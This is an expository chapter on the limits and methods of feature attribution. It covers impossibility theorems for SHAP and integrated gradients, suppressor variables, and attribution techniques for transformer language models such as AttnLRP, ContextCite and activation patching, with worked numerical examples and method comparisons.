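### One score, three behaviours

Even without an attacker, and with a method that works exactly as described, a relevance score may not answer the user's question. Someone refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help. A doctor may want to know whether a network would react to a change in the watermark on an X-ray. Both questions are about how the network's output would change if only one feature changed.

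Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from a large class of methods, those that are complete and linear, can't settle such questions. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

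The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the reference data lies outside the range of values that the user asks about.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with a piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this if the behaviour in question is itself piecewise linear.

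In the worst case, a test that uses only the scores is no better than a coin toss at distinguishing any two behaviours within the range, such as rising and falling. If the test recognises every rising network with a probability of at least 90%, there is a falling network that it recognises with a probability of at most 10%. More generally, the two worst-case probabilities can't add up to more than 1, which is also the total for a coin toss.

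The proof is easiest to see with one feature. If the input is x = 2 and the reference input is 0, completeness alone fixes the score at f(2) − f(0).

| Function | Behaviour near x = 2 | Gradient | Score of any complete method |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = x/2 | rises | 0.5 | 1 |
| y = min(x, 1) | flat | 0 | 1 |
| y = min(x, 3 − x) | falls | −1 | 1 |

All three functions go from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, so they get the same score. Functions that behave the same near the input can also get different scores. If the third function starts at −4 instead of 0 and still reaches 1.5 at x = 1.5, its score rises to 5, while its behaviour near 2 stays the same. When the reference is an average over many inputs, as in SHAP, we can give that average any value we need by changing the function far from x.

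For a network with many features, the proof uses networks that respond to only one of them. Linearity then gives this feature the same score as in the one-feature case.

A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that changing the feature would leave the output the same. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it covers features with many possible values and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. But the researchers made the same kind of inference, from a zero score to "no effect", that the theorem shows to be unreliable for features with many values.

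### Which methods the theorem spares

Gradient maps are not complete, and the table shows that they distinguish the three functions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient is always enough to tell whether a network is sensitive to a feature if the range is small enough. Over a wider range it can fail. For example, min(x, 1) has a gradient of 0 at x = 2, but its output falls once x drops below 1. The theorem also doesn't cover SmoothGrad and LIME, but this doesn't guarantee that they work.

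Occlusion has the same problem, although it is not complete either. On a function of one feature, it also computes f(2) − f(0), so all three functions in the table score 1. They also score 1 under DeepLIFT, which depends on how the network is written and so falls outside most theorems about functions. The proof relies on the score comparing the input with a distant reference.

For the methods it covers, Bilodeau and colleagues' result is stronger than Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem, because the failure occurs around the input the user asked about rather than just somewhere.

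It is still a worst-case result, and trained networks might not behave as badly as the ones in the proof. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues first studied a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient. They proved that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope in at least a quarter of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and considered small changes to a feature, of up to 10% of its range. They asked whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output reacts unusually strongly.

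SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to random. The questions suit local methods better because the questions are about small changes, not the distance to a reference. SHAP is still a poor choice for answering them, and the type of question doesn't explain why the local methods failed on images.

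### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the network. To find out whether the output depends on a feature within a certain range, we can try n random values from the range and see whether the output changes. If the network ignores the feature, this test never gives a false alarm. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, and its slope never exceeds L, the probability of noticing is

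1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n

The limit on the slope matters because without it the whole change could occur within a very narrow interval. For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the change, and five runs have a 92% chance. Even with this limit, relevance scores from complete and linear methods are uninformative in the worst case.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark and the same values of L, ε and δ, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a detection rate above 90%. The user also has to know L, which may be very large for a deep network. Some inputs may be off-manifold, as with the relevance methods, although here the user chooses which changes to test.

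### Rankings that change with retraining

The theorem above concerns the scores of individual networks, while a more recent one concerns many equally good models trained on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking follows the model's own scores, and a stable one is the same for every model. A complete ranking orders every pair of features; the term does not refer here to scores adding up to the output. The scores are global, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP value over many inputs.

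The proof is short. If two features are strongly correlated, one good model may rely mainly on the first and another mainly on the second. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking uses the same order for both models, so it contradicts the scores of one model. For example, if the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the networks y = x1 and y = x2 are always correct on this data but rely on different features.

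A ranking can still be faithful and complete for any one network, so the theorem doesn't show that the network's relevance scores are wrong. It undermines claims about the data or about a type of model that rest on a single training run. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Across 20 training runs that differ only in the random seed, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first in the other runs. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability.

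Their solution is to average the scores over independently trained models and accept ties between interchangeable features. With at least 25 models, the order of a pair of features changed in fewer than 1% of comparisons. But the average describes what training tends to produce. A customer who was refused a loan needs to know about the particular model used in that decision, which may rely entirely on one of two tied features.

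Bilodeau and colleagues proved that relevance scores with both completeness and linearity can fail to reveal how a network behaves. Caraker and colleagues later summarised this theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, which is wrong because SHAP has both.

### Features with no link to the label

A high score can mislead even when it describes the network correctly. Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that a linear model can give a large weight to a feature that has no statistical connection with the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It helps because it contains the same noise as another feature, so the model can use it to subtract the noise from that other feature.

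Suppose one microphone records a signal z together with traffic noise n, and a second microphone records only the noise:

x1 = z + n, x2 = n

The label is z, and z and n are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The second microphone alone is useless for predicting the label. The first alone allows 75% accuracy, because half the time x1 = 0, which leaves the label undecided. The model y = x1 − x2 is always right.

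When z = 1 and n = −1, the input is (0, −1) and the output is 1. With a reference input of zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, basic LRP and Shapley values all give x1 a score of 0 and x2, which has no link to the label, a score of 1. Shapley values with the conditional average give each feature 0.5, so x2 still receives relevance when the method is restricted to realistic inputs.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores for a similar problem with Gaussian noise in both features. The best possible classifier is linear, and the ratio of its weights is w2/w1 = −c·s1/s2, where c is the correlation between the two noises and s1 and s2 are their standard deviations. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.703 and −0.711, so the suppressor's weight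 is slightly larger in magnitude.

Deletion tests don't reveal this as an error, because removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse. With the same numbers, setting its weight to zero raises the mean squared error by 0.25, compared with 1.02 for the informative feature. The "pattern" of Haufe and colleagues, which measures how each feature varies together with the model's output, does give the suppressor zero, because the output in the microphone example equals z, which is independent of the noise in x2.

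Wilming and colleagues tentatively define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By this definition, the scores of most methods they studied are wrong. One objection is that the network can use a feature that lacks this association. Without x2, the microphone model could not tell the two labels apart when x1 is 0, so a method that gave x2 no relevance would misdescribe the computation. Wilming and colleagues themselves show why the best classifier needs x2.

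The reply is right if the question is what the network relies on. The definition is better suited to someone who wants to learn about the world. For example, a doctor who sees high relevance on a region of a brain scan may conclude that the disease affects that region, when it might only help the network cancel noise from elsewhere in the scan. A relevance map also doesn't distinguish a suppressor from a misleading cue such as the source tag on the horse pictures, which, unlike a suppressor, was statistically associated with the label. Telling them apart requires checking the data for an association between the feature and the label.

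## How do the three families work on language models?

All three families can explain language models, with tokens (words or parts of words) in place of pixels. The model is usually a transformer, whose attention and normalisation layers need more care than the weighted sums and ReLUs of a simple image classifier.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer represents each token by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. To update one token, an attention unit (or head) computes a score xi for every token it can see and turns these scores into weights with the softmax function:

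si = exp(xi) / (exp(x1) + … + exp(xn))

The weights s1, …, sn are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is s1·v1 + … + sn·vn, where the value vi holds information from token i.

Feed-forward layers then process each token separately, and normalisation layers keep the numbers in a stable range. RMSNorm, which many recent models use, divides each number in a token's list by the list's root mean square, then multiplies it by a learned constant. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write text, the model picks a token, adds it to the input and repeats.

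An attention weight measures only how much of a token's value one head uses. It doesn't show what that value contains or what later layers do with it, so it isn't a relevance score by itself, though it looks like one.

### One token, two tokens or a whole answer

The simplest output to explain is the logit of one token. But a logit can be high for reasons that have little to do with the user's question. A comma, for example, is plausible almost anywhere. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore explains the difference between the logit of a wrong token that the model wrote and the logit of a token that would have led to a correct answer.

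In one example, Tan and colleagues examined a small model that had to write a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas. The model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then added a comma. They asked why the comma had a higher logit than "and". Words with positive scores favoured the comma, and words with negative scores favoured "and".

The contrast token plays a similar role to a reference input, so the scores depend on it. When Tan and colleagues tried three other contrast tokens for each of 12 failures, on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same.

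A common way to explain a whole response is to explain each of its tokens and add up the scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this ignores how earlier parts of the response influence later ones. Suppose a model writes an intermediate result that depends only on sentence A of the prompt, then a final answer that depends 80% on this result and 20% on sentence B. The direct scores for the final answer are 0 for A and 0.2 for B. Their method, CAGE, also counts A's influence through the intermediate result, which gives A a score of 0.8.

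CAGE reportedly made scores more faithful by up to 40% on average. To keep the calculation stable, it sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It therefore can't show that a sentence counted against the answer.

### Gradients on token embeddings

Backpropagation gives one derivative for each number in a token's embedding, which can change by small amounts even though a word can't. Researchers get a single score per token by taking the length of this gradient, or by multiplying each derivative by the corresponding number in the embedding and adding up the products (gradient times input). The gradient describes the effect of small changes to the embedding, which usually don't turn it into the embedding of another word, so it depends on off-manifold inputs.

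Saturation and shattered gradients affect transformers too, but *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and normalisation layers as the main reasons simple gradient explanations are unreliable for these models.

Doubling all the inputs to an RMSNorm layer also doubles their root mean square, so the outputs stay the same. The sum of an output's gradient times input scores measures how much that output responds when all inputs grow in proportion, so at this layer the scores always add up to zero. For the inputs (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54 and the first output is 3/3.54 = 0.85, leaving out the learned constant. The scores for that output are 0.54 and −0.54, which add up to zero instead of 0.85.

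Attention causes the opposite error because it multiplies weights by values, and gradient times input counts each product twice, once for each factor.

Integrated gradients avoids both errors because it is complete, but it needs a reference embedding, such as all zeros.

### Deleting parts of the prompt

Partial-input methods have an advantage with text, because we can delete a passage without choosing a replacement colour. Deleting single words often leaves broken sentences, but deleting whole sentences usually leaves readable text. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this to find out which sentences of a source text led a model to its answer:

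1. Let the model answer a question about the text.
2. Delete a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with probability 1/2, and compute the probability p that the model would now give the same answer. Repeat this with other subsets.
3. Convert each p to ln(p/(1 − p)). A linear function can take any value, and so can this quantity, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1.
4. Fit a linear function of the sentences with the Lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero. The coefficients are the relevance scores.

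This method is essentially LIME with all masks weighted equally. It needs few runs because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs with random sentences deleted were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while occlusion would have needed 98 runs. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

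A chatbot's citation should support its answer, whereas a high ContextCite score means that the sentence led to the answer. If the model misread a sentence, there may be no citation that supports its claim, but ContextCite can identify that sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use the scores to detect text that an attacker has planted to control the answer.

A linear function can't represent an answer that requires two facts together, as in the AND network. *SPEX* (2025) searches for such interactions in inputs with more than 1,000 features. It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of features. To see what these terms look like, let ui be 1 if feature i is present and −1 if it is missing. With a reference value of 0, the two small networks are

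OR: 0.75 + 0.25·u1 + 0.25·u2 − 0.25·u1·u2

AND: 0.25 + 0.25·u1 + 0.25·u2 + 0.25·u1·u2

Apart from the constant, only the sign of the interaction differs.

An input with 1,000 features has about 166 million possible three-feature interactions, so testing each one is impractical. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and finds them with methods from channel coding, the theory of error-correcting codes. These codes are used for a similar problem, locating a few errors in a long message from a limited number of checks.

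In the paper's tests on sentiment, reading comprehension and questions that combine several documents, SPEX was more faithful than the alternatives. It can fail when many interactions matter, and it may still need too many runs for a slow model. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that the human annotations used to check SPEX list individual words, so they can't confirm that the model combined those words as SPEX suggests.

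### Averaging over missing words

A language model can also supply its own replacements. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by

ln [P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | prompt with this token unknown)]

The denominator averages over every token that could fill the gap, weighting each by its probability under the model. This is the conditional average from the definition of the characteristic function.

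Suppose only "France" and "Italy" can fill the blank in "The capital of … is", with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The model answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 for France and 0.01 for Italy. With the country unknown, the probability of "Paris" is 0.2·0.9 + 0.8·0.01 = 0.188, so "France" gets a score of ln(0.9/0.188) ≈ 1.57.

The replacements are as realistic as the model can make them. But a vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, so the exact sum takes a lot of computation for a long prompt. Shilpika and colleagues applied the method to eight models and only seven prompts.

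### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended LRP to the attention layers of transformers. Weighted sums keep the usual LRP rules, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that activation functions such as ReLU pass relevance back unchanged. The other layers need new rules:

- Products: a weight and the value it multiplies each get half the relevance of their product, as with Shapley values and a reference of 0.
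- Softmax: if the attention weights have relevances R1, …, Rn, the score xi gets xi·(Ri − si·(R1 + … + Rn)). This is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone.
- Normalisation: the rule treats the divisor as a constant. Each output of the layer then depends on only one input and passes all its relevance to that input, so the scores no longer cancel.

Suppose an attention head gives two tokens scores of 1.1 and 0, which become weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Both tokens have a value of 4, so the output is 0.75·4 + 0.25·4 = 4, and we set its relevance to 4 as well. The two products contribute 3 and 1. We split each contribution equally between the weight and the value, so the weights get 1.5 and 0.5, and so do the values. The softmax rule then gives the first score a relevance of 1.1·(1.5 − 0.75·2) = 0, and the second also gets 0. This makes sense because, when both tokens have the same value,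 changing the scores doesn't change the output.

If the second value is 0 instead, the output and its relevance are 3, and the first value and the first weight get 1.5 each. The softmax rule passes on only 1.1·(1.5 − 0.75·1.5) ≈ 0.41 of the weight's share. The other 1.09 is lost, so AttnLRP isn't complete. This happens because a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are 0, so part of its output acts like a bias.

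An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. It avoids losing relevance at the softmax but doesn't explain why the head attended to one token and not another. The same choice arises for the gates in LSTMs.

The product rule also depends on how the network groups its multiplications. If it computes (a·b)·c, then a and b each get a quarter of the relevance and c gets half. If it computes a·(b·c), then a gets half. The rule can therefore give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, as LRP's older rules can.

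*Revisiting LRP* points out that existing LRP methods gave no relevance to positional encodings, even though transformers need these encodings for information about token order.

AttnLRP takes about as long as one backward pass, because it can be implemented as gradient times input with modified derivatives. Achtibat and colleagues found it more faithful than existing methods on language models such as LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b, and on vision transformers.

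### DynamicLRP

AttnLRP's software supports only a few model designs and needs an adapted copy of each. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) avoid this by writing rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, from which neural-network software builds every layer. Their program, DynamicLRP, applies these rules to the record of operations that neural-network software already keeps for computing gradients.

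This record doesn't contain everything LRP needs. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so the software doesn't store a and b, but LRP uses their values to divide the relevance of c between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues towards the input until it finds stored numbers from which it can recompute a and b, and then divides the relevance.

DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92%) in 15 models for text, images and sound, including Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. The program can therefore run on many designs, but this coverage does not show that its scores are right for all of them. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on only four of the models.

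On a vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias covered image patches from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two output curves. DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, which is unsurprising because they had set DynamicLRP's rules to imitate AttnLRP. Gradient times input scored −0.003, close to the −0.023 for random relevance scores.

They also tested two language models that find answers in a passage. The highest-scoring token was in the model's answer in 97.5% of cases for one and 98.6% for the other. This is a fairly easy test, because a method could pass it without showing which other words led the model to the answer.

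### Comparisons on language models

Tan and colleagues compared AttnLRP, CP-LRP and the plain gradient on 60 failures of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters. The failures came from tests of instruction following, programming, mathematics and long tasks with software tools. For each failure, they masked the highest-scoring input tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction.

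| Method | Tokens masked on average | Failures in which the prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 60 of 60 |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 60 of 60 |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 58 of 60 |

In the itinerary example, both LRP variants gave high scores to "not allowed" and "commas", while the gradient favoured "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

The number of tokens separates the methods better than the share of changed predictions, since the gradient missed only two cases. Tan and colleagues call a changed prediction a "fix", but the new token need not be correct. They didn't test gradient times input or integrated gradients, which, like LRP, measure contribution. Some of the gap may come from comparing LRP's contributions with the gradient's sensitivities.

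In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared those methods with their own, LTP, which also works backwards through the network. LTP borrows AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax and by default divides products equally. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measured the probability of the correct next token, then repeated the test with all the other tokens set to zero instead. The table shows the difference between the two results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over different numbers of tokens. Higher values are better.

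| Method | Facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

LTP was best on all three tasks, but raw attention weights came close on questions about a passage, where the answer depends on one short span. Attention weights did much worse on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. The plain gradient did about as well as random scores on two of the three tasks. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' result, but LTP's inventors ran the test, and it didn't include AttnLRP.

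Both tests remove tokens in order of relevance. Another type of test uses each score as the probability of keeping the token, so the size of the scores matters too. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in an earlier version of this test. On film reviews, random scores preserved the output better than DeepLIFT (0.132 against 0.087) only because they kept more of the text, an average of 80 words against 20.

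To correct this, they raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 keep 45% of two tokens on average, and taking their square roots, 0.9 and 0.3, raises this to 60%.

With this correction, no method was clearly best at finding tokens that preserve the output. Only gradient times input ranked in the top three on both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, was best at finding tokens whose removal changes the output. It got 0.919 against DeepLIFT's 0.887 on one model, but only 0.520 against 0.517 on the other, where random scores got 0.499. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained.

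Gradient-based methods therefore do better here than in the other two comparisons. Huang and Chan didn't test any version of LRP, so this doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues' test, where LRP did better than the gradient. Huang and Chan's results suggest that a method can identify one or two decisive tokens without giving useful scores to the rest.

Integrated gradients also did better than KernelSHAP and an attention-based method in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, a small study by Kancharla (2026). The evidence is weak because Kancharla judged the maps by eye and tested only one small model, which classifies the sentiment of short sentences.

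### Training a model on masked text

All these tests run the model on text with missing parts, which most language models are never trained on. Wäldchen and colleagues avoided this problem in Connect Four by hiding pieces during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for text.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in gaps in a text rather than only continue it. During training, each token has probability t of being replaced by a mask symbol, where t varies from 0 to 1, and the model has to restore the original tokens. It therefore learns that the symbol means there is no information at that position. Masking a word to measure its relevance then gives the model a kind of input it saw in training.

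The training objective also suits partial-input methods. Unlike the Connect Four agents, the model is trained to predict missing tokens from whichever ones are visible, so it can act as its own surrogate for the conditional average.

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The design also includes a layer of human-readable concepts, so this comparison doesn't show how the masking alone affects performance.

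The approach doesn't help with existing models. Masking also measures a different effect from deletion. If we mask the instruction not to use commas, the input still indicates that some instruction may be there, whereas deleting it gives the model a prompt without one.

### Scoring a model's internal parts

The same ideas can measure how much an attention head or another internal part contributes to an output.

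Activation patching is the counterpart of occlusion. Researchers run the model on two prompts that call for different answers, such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" and a version with other names. They rerun one prompt, replacing the output of a single attention head with its output from the other prompt. The change in the logits is the head's score. This measures the head's effect directly, but each component requires a separate run.

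Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear approximation:

effect of a part ≈ gradient with respect to its output × change in its output

One backward pass provides the gradients for all parts, but the approximation can miss large effects. In the OR network, the weighted sum inside the ReLU is −1 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for (0, 0). Copying the sum from the (0, 0) run into the (1, 1) run lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the ReLU's gradient at −1 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change.

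*RelP* (2025) introduced relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a factor from LRP's rules. With the basic rule, this factor equals the gradient in a plain ReLU network, so relevance patching would not help in this example. Transformers also contain normalisation, attention and smoother activation functions, where the factor and the gradient differ. In tests on eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, with 100 prompts about who receives an object, relevance patching agreed better with activation patching than attribution patching did. The improvement was clearest for the outputs of feed-forward layers and for the running total to which every layer adds its output.

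Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on the same kind of task with both LTP and activation patching. The correlation between the scores was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The correlation between the full rankings was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. They report that scoring the input on questions about a passage took 129 seconds with LTP and 5,371 seconds with activation patching.
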